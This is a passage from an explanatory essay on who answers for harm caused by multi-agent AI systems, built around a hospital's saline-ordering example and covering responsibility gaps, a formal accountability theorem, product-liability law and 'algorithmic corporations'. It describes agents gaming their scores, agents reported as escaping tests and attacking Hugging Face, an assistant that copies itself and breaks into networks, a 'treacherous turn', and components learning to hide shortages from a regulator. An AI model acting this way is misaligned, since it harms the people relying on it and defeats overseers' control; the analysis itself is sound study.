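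But most of those runs did not succeed. Restarting the whole task fixed at most 6.9% of the failures within three attempts, even when the agents received criticism of their earlier answer. Many of the runs that avoided the original failure must have failed in some other way, so the tester has to check whether the system completes the task, not just whether the original fault is gone.

Luan and colleagues built a tool that makes the test fairer. It records every answer the agents receive from their models and other software. To test a repair, it plays the recording back up to the suspected step, makes one change there and lets the rest of the run proceed normally. With one attempt per failure, this fixed 20% of them. Playing back a run without a repair reproduced the original failure 81% of the time, so the outcome still depends partly on chance after the recording ends. A careful tester would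 run the repaired and unrepaired versions several times each and compare how often they succeed.

Ma and colleagues also test a suspected fault by changing that step and continuing the run from there, three times for each change. After the changes, 18% to 28% of runs succeeded on web-based tasks and 49% on a set of mathematics problems. On the web tasks, 29% to 67% of the tests were inconclusive, often because an agent had not carried out the changed instruction. In those cases, a failed repair does not rule out the suspected step as the cause.

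The check also has to last long enough. If the hospital's manager corrected only the forecaster's exaggerated requests, she would find nothing wrong in a two-week trial, because the correction causes a longer shortage that begins only after the third week. A simulation of all four components would have to cover a few months to be a fair test. After retraining the unified agent, the manager could check whether its first few orders had risen to 100 cartons, but would have to keep watching for any new way of saving money that the agent had learned.

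## Who is responsible when no single part caused the harm?

Repairing the hospital's ordering system protects future patients, but somebody may still have to answer for the operations already postponed. *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) sets out three standard conditions for holding a person responsible for an outcome. The person must have chosen their conduct freely, that conduct must have helped to cause the outcome, and they must have had a reasonable opportunity to do something else. What they knew, or should have known, also counts. Most writers on the subject assume that today's AI systems cannot deserve blame, so they look for responsibility among the people who built, sold, bought and ran the system.

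### Many hands and responsibility gaps

Sometimes the search fails because too many people contributed. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in 1980. He was writing about governments, where so many officials shape a policy that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Mark Bovens later studied the problem in other institutions. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed it among four barriers to accountability that computers create. Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues (2022) revisit the list for machine learning. The other three barriers are that developers excuse errors as unavoidable bugs, that people blame the computer, and that firms own software without being liable for it. The hospital's manager would be blaming the computer if she told patients that "the system" had run out of saline.

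The search can also fail when there is only one machine and one owner, because nobody could have foreseen or controlled what the machine did. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that the makers and operators of a learning machine cannot predict its behaviour and so cannot fairly be blamed for it. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007.

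The hospital's composite has many hands, since four firms and a manager all contributed to the shortages, but it has no clear responsibility gap, because a simulation would have revealed the first shortage in advance. The unified agent involves fewer people, but the manager who chose the score and the firm that built the agent can still blame each other. Its five missing cartons a week don't create a gap either, because they follow from the score. A gap might open if the agent learned something that no reasonable test would have revealed. Suppose that after a year of good service it began cancelling confirmed orders to get a discount on the replacements. The wards would run short, and there might be nobody who should have foreseen it.

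Both problems can arise in one case. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes AI agents that hire people through online job platforms. An agent could divide a crime into errands that each look harmless, and its user might have asked only for something legal. Many people would have contributed to the crime without knowing it, and the law does not recognize the agent that planned it as a person or as having a mind.

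Responsibility also covers several things that can go missing separately. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four gaps, as *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* explains in surveying the debate. The hospital could face any of them:

| Gap | What is missing | In the composite | In the unified agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Culpability** | Somebody who deserves blame | Each firm's component followed its rules | The agent did what its score rewarded |
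| **Moral accountability** | Somebody who can explain what happened | The explanation is spread over four firms' records | The score explains the shortage, unless the agent has learned something new |
| **Public accountability** | An explanation that the public can obtain from an institution | The hospital cannot explain software it doesn't own | The hospital cannot explain a model it can't inspect |
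| **Active responsibility** | People who know their duties and act on them in advance | Nobody has the job of watching the whole system | The manager sees a full storeroom and checks nothing |

Closing one gap may leave the others open. Complete records could let the manager explain the shortage to patients without making anyone blameworthy. A firm could also accept the blame without being able to explain what went wrong.

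### Nobody responsible, or several

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, formalize part of this problem in logic. They define an agent as responsible for a bad outcome if it had an action that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. If no agent had such an action, there is a responsibility gap. If several did, there is diffusion of responsibility, and each can blame the others. Matthias's responsibility gap instead concerns what people could have foreseen. Jiang and Naumov suggest passing responsibility for an artificial agent to its owner or manufacturer, so each of the hospital's components can represent the firm that supplied it.

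Responsibility was diffused in the week of the dropped zero, when either the forecaster or the buyer alone could have prevented the shortage. In Jiang and Naumov's example, the fish in a river die only if two factories both pollute it, so both factories are responsible and each can blame the other.

To see how a gap can arise, suppose a delivery requires the forecaster to request saline, then the planner to allow the request, the buyer to place the order and the checker to approve payment. The forecaster and planner do their part, but the buyer waits for its discount and the wards run out. The buyer's firm is not responsible on this definition, because the checker might have refused to pay even for a prompt order. The checker's firm isn't responsible either, because there was no order to pay for. Jiang and Naumov describe a similar case in US states where a prisoner on death row can receive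 clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If the board refuses and the prisoner later turns out to be innocent, neither the board nor the governor could have guaranteed a different result.

Most people would still blame the buyer. In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees (2018) use a less demanding test, which is whether the agent could have acted in a way that was less likely to contribute to the outcome. Ordering promptly would have been such an action, so by this test the buyer's firm is responsible. Whether the hospital has a responsibility gap therefore depends on how much control an agent needs to be responsible.

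Some outcomes have no responsible party even on the weaker test. Braham and van Hees call these "responsibility voids" and give the example of two friends who agree to meet but forget to say at which of two places. They choose different places and miss each other. Neither friend is responsible, because neither could have made a choice with better odds of meeting.

Voting can lead a composite to a decision that none of its components supports. Suppose three components judge a new supplier on safety, price and punctuality, and the composite accepts the supplier if a majority approves it on each quality. The first component finds it unsafe, the second too expensive and the third too slow, but each approves it on the other two qualities. Every quality passes by two votes to one, so the composite accepts the supplier, although each component would have rejected it. The philosopher Philip Pettit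 has argued that nobody is individually responsible for such a decision. Braham and van Hees (2009) consider that conclusion too quick. Each component could have made acceptance less likely by voting against the supplier on every quality, but only by giving two false answers, and it is doubtful that this counts as a reasonable alternative.

Braham and van Hees also prove that, in a large class of situations, a procedure that lets no single party dictate the outcome can rule out voids only by allowing fragmentation, in which different people answer for different features of the same outcome. The buyer's firm might answer for the late order and the checker's firm for the supplier's delay in making the next delivery. This seems fair to the firms, but a patient whose operation was postponed would have to pursue each of them for part of the explanation.

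### Responsibility for the gap itself

Changing the order of decisions can sometimes leave one party clearly responsible. If a person acted last and could always obtain emergency saline, only that person could guarantee a supply, so they would be the one responsible for a shortage. But Jiang and Naumov assume that whoever acts later knows every earlier choice, so in their model a person who had to review 200 orders a minute would be responsible for failures they had no time to notice.

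In a companion paper, *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025), Jiang and Naumov look for somebody who is responsible for the gap. If the hospital's buyer had ordered promptly, only the checker could still have stopped the delivery, and the checker's firm would have been responsible for doing so. The buyer's firm could therefore have made sure that somebody was accountable, and because it didn't, it is "second-order" responsible. If the buyer's firm had been unable to close the gap, Jiang and Naumov would look for somebody responsible at the third order, and so on. They prove that when *n* agents each act once in turn, somebody is always responsible at order *n* or lower, provided the harm was avoidable.

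The result is weaker than it sounds. If the forecaster never requested any saline, its firm would be only fourth-order responsible, even though that omission made every later step impossible. The hospital's components also act every week rather than once, so the four-order limit does not apply to them.

In a more natural example from Jiang and Naumov, nobody reviews a paper submitted to a conference because the chair never assigned a reviewer. The chair is responsible for the fact that no reviewer is responsible for the missing review. A hospital manager is in the same position after connecting four components without giving anyone the job of keeping the shelves full.

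Finding gaps in advance can be hard when a composite has many components. If each component makes one yes-or-no decision, a manager could check all 16 combinations for four components by hand, but 20 components have about a million. Jiang and Naumov show that checking such systems for gaps or diffusion belongs to classes of problems with no known efficient general method.

### Do the gaps matter?

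Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, doubts that the kind of responsibility gap Matthias describes is a serious problem. He imagines an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks. If it injures bystanders in a way she could not have predicted, she is still to blame, because she should have taken more care. The same is true of people who are reckless or intend harm, so a gap can arise only if everyone involved took due care. Königs challenges those who worry about gaps to describe the cases that remain.

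This also answers the worry that responsibility gaps would remove people's reasons to be careful, because careless people can still be blamed, punished and asked to pay compensation. Königs adds that it may be fair to make someone pay for damage even if they don't deserve blame for it.

Sparrow also objects that killing people without anyone being responsible treats them like vermin. A bereaved family might feel the same about a hospital that blamed its software. Königs replies that people can show respect in other ways, above all by preventing deaths, and that a machine might prevent more of them. That is a reason to use a safer machine, but the family would still not know whom to ask for an explanation.

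Königs's argument works well for the hospital's unified agent, since a manager who left postponed operations out of the agent's score was probably careless. It is less decisive for the composite. Königs has a single engineer do all the work in his example to set aside the problem of many hands, but in the hospital, each firm may have tested its own component thoroughly. If anyone was careless, they failed to test the four components together, and people could reasonably disagree about whether the firms or the manager should have done that.

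Champagne (2025) replies in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* that a gap in responsibility is a problem by definition. Königs had anticipated this argument. If a "gap" means an absence of responsibility that ought not to exist, he would say that there are no gaps. They therefore disagree partly about what "gap" means.

*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* sets out Daniel Tigard's argument that responsibility gaps don't exist. He reasons that if responsibility can be traced to a person, there is no gap. If it can't, and machines are not fit to be blamed, then it was a mistake to demand a culprit and nothing is missing. *The risks of autonomous machines* reaches a similar conclusion but finds a different problem, a "control gap" in machines that are riskier than is morally acceptable. On this view, the hospital should worry less about whom to blame for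 the fourth week and more about why it switched on a system that nobody had tested as a whole.

Other writers separate the duty to put things right from blame. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, cite Tigard's forward-looking "corrective responsibility" and a proposal by Trystan Goetze under which people answer for systems they are closely connected to, even if they did nothing wrong. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* considers whether people can take responsibility for harm caused by AI simply by saying that they do. The hospital's manager could announce before the system started that she would answer for any shortage, compensate patients and have the fault fixed. Patients would know whom to approach, but the promise would be worth little if she had no budget and no power over the four firms.

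*Governing Generative AI in Healthcare* proposes that hospitals assign a named owner to each of six tasks before using a system, including checking that the model is safe for its purpose and deciding how to catch errors. This would help most with the active-responsibility gap. For a composite, the list would also need to include testing the components together.

### The Accountability Incompleteness Theorem

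Tibebu and Shemtaga claim a stronger result, that in some systems no way of dividing responsibility among individuals can be legitimate. Their theorem covers groups in which people and AI agents act together. It requires a legitimate division of responsibility to satisfy four axioms for every type of outcome:

- **Attributability:** only those who helped to cause the outcome bear any responsibility for it.
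- **Foreseeability bound:** nobody's share is larger than the probability they could have given to the outcome, knowing what they knew and what they chose to do.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one share reaches a fixed minimum, so that responsibility is not spread too thinly to mean anything.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 100%.

Responsibility is hard to assign when feedback loops include both people and machines. A doctor and a diagnostic model form such a loop if the model's suggestions influence the doctor and the doctor's corrections influence the model's next suggestions. C_min is the smallest such loop in the system, and |C_min| is the number of people and machines in it.

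Each machine also has an autonomy score. One part measures how often the machine acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the other how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Multiplying them gives the score, so a machine with 0.8 on the first and 0.5 on the second scores 0.4. The theorem uses the lowest score of any machine in a mixed loop, written Λ̂. It states that no division of responsibility can satisfy all four axioms when

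Λ̂ > 1 − 1/|C_min|

The main idea of the proof takes four steps:

1. Choose an outcome that only the members of the smallest loop can affect. By attributability, nobody else bears any responsibility for it.
2. Every member's prediction of that outcome depends on what at least one autonomous machine will do. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no member can therefore foresee it with a probability above 1 − Λ̂, so no share can exceed that figure.
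3. All the shares together can then come to at most |C_min| × (1 − Λ̂).
4. Completeness requires a total of 1, which is impossible if that maximum is smaller.

Suppose Λ̂ is 0.7, so that each member can bear at most 30% of the responsibility. Two members can bear 60% between them and three can bear 90%, while five have more than enough capacity. The threshold rises with the size of the loop because a larger loop has more members to take a share:

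| Members of the smallest loop | Threshold for Λ̂ | Most they can bear when Λ̂ is 0.7 | Responsibility left over |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.50 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 90% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 150% | None |

This is almost the reverse of the problem of many hands, in which extra contributors make responsibility harder to assign. The theorem covers only whether the shares of responsibility can add up, not how hard it is to find out who did what. Its formula gives a threshold of 0.50 for a unified agent in a loop with one manager, and 0.80 for a composite whose only loop runs through a manager and four components. The composite could therefore be more autonomous before the theorem applied. It would lose that advantage if the manager also exchanged feedback directly with one component, because the smallest loop would then have two members.

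Tibebu and Shemtaga open with a hospital system that reallocates ventilators against the doctors' protocol, and ask who is accountable when a patient dies. Their simplified model of such a system has a Λ̂ of 0.175, below the threshold of 0.67, so by their own calculation responsibility can be fully assigned. The component that allocates resources acts more independently than the other two, but its autonomy does not count in the calculation because it is not in a loop with a doctor. A model of financial trading has a Λ̂ of 0.621, which is closer to the threshold but still below it.

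### Testing the theorem

Of the axioms, a court would probably drop the foreseeability bound first. Suppose a driver runs a red light knowing that there is a 1% chance of hitting someone, and does hit someone. The bound limits the driver's responsibility to 1%. A court would be more likely to ask whether such an accident was reasonably foreseeable and, if it was, hold the driver fully responsible. Courts also give up completeness when they find that nobody was at fault and leave the loss with the victim. Tibebu and Shemtaga calculate that relaxing completeness, so that only half of the responsibility has to be assigned, raises the threshold for a loop of three from 0.67 to 0.83.

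The red-light case also shows a problem in the mathematics. If two careless drivers each thought there was a 1% chance of a crash, the axioms would leave 98% of the responsibility unassigned, even though no machine was involved. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that a legitimate division always exists below the threshold, but their proof assumes that the members' probabilities add up to at least 1. The total is usually less than 1 for rare accidents, the kind people most often argue about.

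Common outcomes create the opposite difficulty, because people can predict them without understanding the machine. Once the hospital's unified agent starts leaving the wards short, a manager who knew nothing about its reasoning could predict next week's shortage almost with certainty, however high the agent's autonomy score. The second step of the proof therefore does not hold in general. A formula in the paper's appendix accounts for how common the outcome is, but the limit of 1 − Λ̂ does not.

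The theorem also assumes that machines can bear some of the responsibility. If only people can, the published threshold is much too high. In a loop with one person and two machines, responsibility could not be fully assigned once Λ̂ is above zero, because the person's share can be at most 1 − Λ̂ and nobody else could take the rest.

The theorem also depends a good deal on how it models action. Each machine mixes two policies, one that follows people's wishes and one of its own, and its autonomy sets the proportions. Tibebu and Shemtaga show that small departures from this mixture move the threshold only slightly, and they offer a more general condition for machines that don't fit it. They also assume that feedback dies down until the system settles. The hospital's composite, as described, has no person in the loop. Even if the manager joined, it would fall outside the theorem because its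 swings between shortage and glut grow. The theorem doesn't cover a weapon that acts entirely alone, the sort of machine that worried Sparrow.

Tibebu and Shemtaga tested their formulas on 3,000 randomly generated systems, each with five people and five machines. Responsibility was left over in every system that had a mixed loop and a Λ̂ above the threshold, and in none below it. But the program calculated the leftover share as 1 − |C_min| × (1 − Λ̂), which is positive exactly when Λ̂ exceeds the threshold, so a correctly written program had to produce this result. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that these tests check only internal consistency, and that somebody would still have to measure autonomy in real systems.

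These problems weaken the theorem's claim of impossibility more than its practical advice, which is to focus on loops in which people and machines keep adjusting to each other, and to make machines more predictable to the people in those loops. Tibebu and Shemtaga also suggest assigning responsibility to groups when individual shares don't add up to the whole.

### What composition adds

A unified agent already raises most of these difficulties, and a composite of several learning agents raises all the same ones. A composite of simple programs may raise fewer, because its behaviour is easier to foresee.

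In a composite, harm can also arise from the connections between parts. After a shortage, the firms behind the buyer, the planner and the checker can each truthfully say that their part worked. The firm that built the unified agent cannot use that excuse, because it designed the whole product. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* argues that responsibility gaps come from the way people structure delegation and not from complexity. The hospital example fits that view, because there would be much less doubt about who was responsible if one firm had sold the same four components as a package, or if the contracts had named who must test them together.

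Responsibility is harder to assign when nobody assembled the composite. When each company in a supply chain runs its own ordering agent, no manager chose the combination, and no company can test the others' agents without permission. If the agents' orders amplify one another until a hospital runs out of saline, nobody is in the position of the conference chair who forgot to assign a reviewer. A regulator or an industry body could have made someone responsible for testing the whole chain, but only if it had the authority to do so before the shortage.

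## Can law and records make a composite answerable?

A court can hold an organisation liable for harm without working out which of its members caused it. How far this helps with an AI composite depends on who owns the parts. When one company owns them all, a victim can sue that company and leave it to find the faulty component. When the parts belong to several companies, the victim has to build a case against each of them, unless the law holds the companies liable as a group.

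### One owner

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants and allows for up to 100 more that the state has yet to identify. The allegations concern the company's decisions, and the state does not try to single out which of the hundreds of agents in the attack broke in. It alleges that OpenAI left out or removed safeguards from models it was testing, ran models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed test environment, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later.

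California argues that this conduct put infrastructure and the public at risk, making OpenAI a "public nuisance" under state law (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also accuses the company of breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about how safely it tested its models. Neither claim requires the state to show what any particular agent was trying to do.

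The state's complaint alleges that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably" and also that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". Both claims can be true, though they seem to conflict. Perhaps nobody could have foreseen which agent would get out or which site it would attack, but a company that runs thousands of capable agents without safeguards can foresee that some agent will do damage. If the court judges the decision to run the tests, this general foresight may be enough.

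*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state wants a court order to stop the harm, the surrender of profits, and \$2,500 for each violation. The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each loss of control were one violation, the total would be little more than \$200,000, but if each misled user were one violation, a million such users would bring it to \$2.5 billion.

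Even a single defendant may not provide good evidence. The California Attorney General complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted documents. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports the company has published since the attack. The suit is less than three weeks old, and no court has ruled on the allegations. A public-interest law nonprofit has also sued OpenAI in a California court over the same attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

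### Several owners

Suppose a hospital's composite lets it run out of saline, and a patient whose operation is delayed as a result suffers a lasting injury and a loss of €100,000. Four firms supplied the composite's forecaster, buyer, planner and checker, and her lawyer has to prove a case against at least one of them.

A defect in a composite is hard to prove because each firm can show that its own component worked, and none of them sold the connections between the components.

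Causation is also difficult to prove. Courts commonly ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. If the checker would have stopped payment on a prompt order too, the buyer's firm can argue that its delay made no difference. Courts have other tests for such cases, but the patient would need both firms' logs to know that her case was one of them.

Some legal claims and most serious crimes also require that somebody had a particular state of mind. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a person in 2030 who taps "Yes" when an assistant offers to speed up the home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheap open-source agents. Three months later, the FBI visits because the home network has been using other people's networks without permission, including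 a defence contractor's, which is a felony. One AI agent approved the route, but nobody will say whose agent it was, and the open-source agents no longer exist. The user intended only to get a faster connection, and the agents that chose the route are not legal persons, so a court cannot find a guilty mind in either.

The law already has two ways of handling harm that involves many contributors. Corporate liability makes a company answer for much of what its employees do at work, so a victim often doesn't need to identify the careless employee. When several defendants are liable for the same damage, joint and several liability lets the victim collect the whole sum from any of them.

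Suppose a court finds the buyer's firm and the checker's firm equally liable, but the buyer's firm is bankrupt. If each firm owed only its share, the patient would get €50,000. Under joint and several liability, she can collect all €100,000 from the checker's firm, which is left with a claim against a bankrupt company. Each firm therefore has a reason to care what its component will be connected to and who makes the other components. But the rule applies only to firms that are already liable, so it doesn't help the patient if she can't prove a case against any of the four.

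### The EU's new product rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, makes it easier to prove such a case. It covers products placed on the market or first put into service after 8 December 2026, so it would not cover a composite that the hospital switched on in November. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

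Software counts as a product under the directive, and a manufacturer can be liable without having been careless. Several of its rules address the patient's difficulties directly:

| The patient's difficulty | What the directive provides | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Each component works on its own | A court must consider how other products will foreseeably affect this one | The maker may not have been able to foresee the combination |
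| The firms hold the evidence | A defendant must disclose relevant evidence once the claim is plausible, or the court presumes a defect | Disclosure must be proportionate, and courts can protect trade secrets |
| The system is too complex to explain | A court must presume a defect or its causal role if proof is excessively difficult and the patient shows that it is likely | The defendant can rebut the presumption |
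| Several firms are liable | The patient can claim the whole sum from any of them | A firm that isn't liable owes nothing |
| An outsider also contributed | The manufacturer still owes the full amount | The patient's own fault can reduce it |

The directive may also settle who should have tested the four components together. Its definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, so a hospital that connected the four components could be the manufacturer of the composite. A component's maker is not liable if the defect comes from the design of the whole product or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer. Together, these rules would direct the patient's claim towards the hospital.

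The patient could still lose. She would have to persuade the court that an ordering system which lets stock run out is unsafe, not just inefficient. The definition also requires the hospital to have put the system into service "in the course of a commercial activity", which a publicly funded hospital might deny.

When nobody assembled the composite, the whole may have no manufacturer. If every company in a supply chain runs its own ordering agent, the maker of each agent is liable only if that agent was itself defective. The patient's best argument would then be the rule about foreseeable interaction. Researchers have known for decades that orders amplify one another along a supply chain, so a firm that sells ordering agents could hardly claim that the effect was unforeseeable.

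Manufacturers can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That exception reopens the responsibility gap that Matthias described. Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt, so the open-source agents in the home-network story might have no liable maker. A company that built such agents into its own product would still be liable for damage they caused.

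If nobody is liable, or the liable firms have gone out of business, the directive lets member states pay victims from a compensation scheme. Such a scheme could pay the patient without anyone identifying the faulty part, but it would not require anyone to explain the shortage to her or prevent another.

A second European law, proposed in September 2022, would have gone further. It would have created a rebuttable "presumption of causality" for damage caused by AI and let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. One of the Parliament's committees called the proposal premature and unnecessary. In February 2025, the European Commission signalled that it would drop the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). The formal notice of withdrawal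 followed on 6 October 2025, as EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) reports.

The loss matters little to the injured patient, because the product directive has its own presumptions and disclosure rules. It matters more to people the directive doesn't cover, such as a wholesaler that lost money in the saline price swings but suffered no injury and no damage to personal property or data. The wholesaler would have to rely on national law and, in most cases, prove that somebody was at fault.

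### Thin and thick identity

All these rules assume that a victim can connect the harmful act to somebody. Arbel and colleagues call that connection thin identity, and compare it to the checks banks make on their customers' identities. It ties each action of an AI to a human principal, the person on whose behalf the AI acts. The link can be hard to trace partly because information is missing, and partly because anyone who uses AI agents risks liability for them and so has a reason to hide it. Starting another copy of a model is also far easier than stealing a person's identity.

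Thick identity means identifying the AI itself as a lasting actor with coherent goals of its own. Arbel and colleagues think the law also needs this, because even a careful owner may be unable to foresee or watch everything an agent does. Their example is a Walmart employee who goes on a killing spree. The company sometimes deserves to pay, because it hired or supervised the employee badly. But the employee knows what is coming and can easily prevent it, so it would be perverse for the law to punish only the company. For the same practical reason, they want the law to be able to penalise AI agents. Whether or not AI is conscious, the argument requires only that an agent pursue goals, that it change course when a penalty would set those goals back, and that the penalty fall on the agent that did the harm.

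The hospital's two systems would respond differently to a penalty. Suppose a regulator fines the hospital €1,000 for a week in which the wards run short, and detects one such week in ten. The unified agent saves €50 a week by leaving out five cartons. If its score counts fines as a cost, the expected fine of €100 outweighs the saving, so it orders the full 100 cartons even if it has no concern for patients. None of the composite's four scores includes the fine, so the forecaster, buyer, planner and checker carry on as before until the manager changes their scores or rules.

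A fine can therefore compensate people harmed by an incoherent composite and put pressure on its owner, but it can't deter the composite itself.

### Algorithmic corporations

To make AI agents deterrable, Arbel and colleagues propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. Like any company, it could own property, sign contracts and defend itself in court. Humans would own it and AIs would run it. Every official act would need a digital certificate, which the owner would give to an AI manager. The manager could pass limited permissions to other AIs, such as permission to place orders up to a certain value.

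The certificate would supply thin identity, since it leads back to a registered owner, who would be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented. Thick identity would have to emerge from ownership and competition. Whatever an AI's long-term goal, it needs money, energy and above all computing power, and an A-corp would hold these in its own name. A manager that gave broad powers to an AI with other goals could lose these resources, so managers would have reason to audit their subordinates and test new ones. Some would do this badly, and their A-corps would waste their resources and fail. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to pursue coherent goals, usually those of their senior AI managers. But they say a large group of lower-level agents might set the goals instead, if the managers depended on its work. Either kind of A-corp would avoid harming people because paying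 damages would use up resources it needed.

The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for a ban on companies run by algorithms, expecting them to be useful mainly for crime, but Arbel and colleagues argue that A-corps would help prevent crime. Nobody has yet run an A-corp, so the case for them rests on reasoning about incentives, which has some weak points.

Competition rewards whatever is profitable, including breaking the law when enforcement is poor. If an offence earns €1,000 and leads to damages of €20,000 one time in fifty, its expected cost is €400, so the A-corps that survived would tend to be the ones that committed it. Competition may also work slowly. Human companies have faced it for centuries, and many still contain departments that obstruct each other.

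A more basic limit is that the certificate works only for acts that need somebody else's cooperation, such as an order that a supplier can refuse without one. An agent that meant to break into a network would need nobody's consent and would leave the certificate out. In the home-network story, the certificate would have shown who paid for the service but not necessarily who chose the route. Arbel and colleagues do not expect voluntary adoption to be enough, and suggest that governments could impose requirements at chokepoints such as access to computing power. If data centres ran only registered agents, an unsigned attack would be easier to trace, although people could still run small models on their own machines.

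### The cost of making a system deterrable

An A-corp would make a composite much more like a unified agent, and the scattered-goals argument is a case against doing that. If the hospital's forecaster had tried to avoid shortages by buying up all the saline in the region, the buyer and planner would have resisted because their own scores would have suffered. A well-run A-corp would remove that kind of resistance. It would also own property, and Grace thought the influence of AI systems would depend partly on whether people let them own it.

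Arbel and colleagues accept that an agent's need for resources is usually a reason to fear it, but they argue that this need also gives the law leverage over it, because an agent that depends on its property has something to lose. One objection they list to their proposal is the "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough to succeed.

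The threat of losing property could deter an A-corp from fraud but might not deter it from trying to escape the law altogether. Suppose an A-corp owns €10 million, and the most a court can do is take all of it. If a fraud would bring in €1 million and has a 50% chance of discovery, the expected loss is €5 million, so the A-corp has no reason to try it. Now suppose it could try to put itself permanently beyond the reach of any court. Success would be worth €2 billion to its goals, and the chance of success is 1%. The expected gain is €20 million and the expected loss is €9.9 million, so an A-corp that weighed only these sums would make the attempt.

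The threat is therefore weakest against the disaster that worries people most. Letting an A-corp grow richer would not clearly help, because it would have more to lose but probably also a better chance of succeeding. A good record would not be very reassuring either, since an A-corp waiting for its chance would have one too.

A composite might be made to respond to fines without acquiring a single goal. The hospital's manager could deduct every fine from all four components' scores and otherwise score them as before. The buyer would then have a reason to order sooner, the planner would still resist hoarding saline, and no component would gain from buying up the region's supply. But all four would benefit from hiding shortages from the regulator, and if they were learning agents with access to the stock records, they might learn to hide them. The regulator would therefore need its own source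 of information, such as reports from the wards.

### Composites that nobody set up

Some composites may have no owner to fine. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear as a "patchwork AGI" made of many agents, none of them generally capable. Most safety research assumes that AGI will be a single system. In a patchwork, one agent might produce a financial report that no single agent could write alone by handing out the work to a second that searches for news, a third that extracts figures from company filings and a fourth that analyses the trends.

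Tomašev and colleagues compare groups of AI agents to corporations, which can do things no single employee could and can have aims that differ from their members' aims. The comparison supports their view that somebody has to govern the group as well as each agent in it. In law, it also suggests that a group of agents could answer for a decision that none of its members made, as a company does.

The analogy is weaker on the question of who would pay. A company can answer for its employees because it has a registered name, property that a court can seize, and directors who must appear when summoned. A group of agents that formed by trading services with one another would have none of these, and it might have dissolved by the time a victim sued. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people may not immediately recognise a patchwork AGI, and that the problem of many hands makes it difficult to track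 accountability in large groups of agents.

They propose four layers of defence: the design of the market in which agents trade, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. The market would be separate from the open internet and from real financial systems. Agents would get outside information through approved gateways, and a person would check their outputs before they affected anything outside the market. This could make the group somewhat easier to hold accountable, because a victim could go to whoever ran the market, who would know which agents had taken part and could exclude them.

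Tomašev and colleagues note that the layers must fail for largely unrelated reasons. If each of four layers independently missed 10% of harmful acts, only one act in 10,000 would get past them all. But if the market's reputation scores, the monitors and the regulator all relied on the same log, a false entry that got past one would get past the others. Those three layers would then amount to one, and one harmful act in 100 would get through.

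### What a record can prove

Engineers can keep several kinds of record of what a composite does, but each proves less than it may appear to. The hospital's dropped zero is a useful test of these records. The forecaster requested 10 cartons instead of 100, the buyer ordered 10 without questioning the number, and the wards ran out.

| Record | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
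| **Agent identifier:** a digital signature on each message | Someone with the buyer's secret key sent the order for 10 | Whether that was the buyer, or someone who had copied the key |
| **Delegation record:** who gave whom permission to do what | The manager had authorised the buyer to place orders of this size | Whether the buyer should have placed this one |
| **Provenance record:** where information came from and whether it has changed | The figure of 10 came from the forecaster, and nobody altered it on the way | Whether the wards needed 10 cartons |
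| **Causal audit:** a replay of the run with one step corrected | Requesting 100 would have prevented the shortage in the replay | Whether it would have done so in the hospital, if the record omits something or chance played a part |

The identifier, delegation record and provenance record could all be complete and accurate that week. Together they would give the patient's lawyer a reliable account of who did what, which is most of what thin identity requires, but they would not show that the order was a mistake. The causal audit would flag both the forecaster's request and the buyer's failure to question it, but the court would still have to decide which firm had the duty to get the order right.

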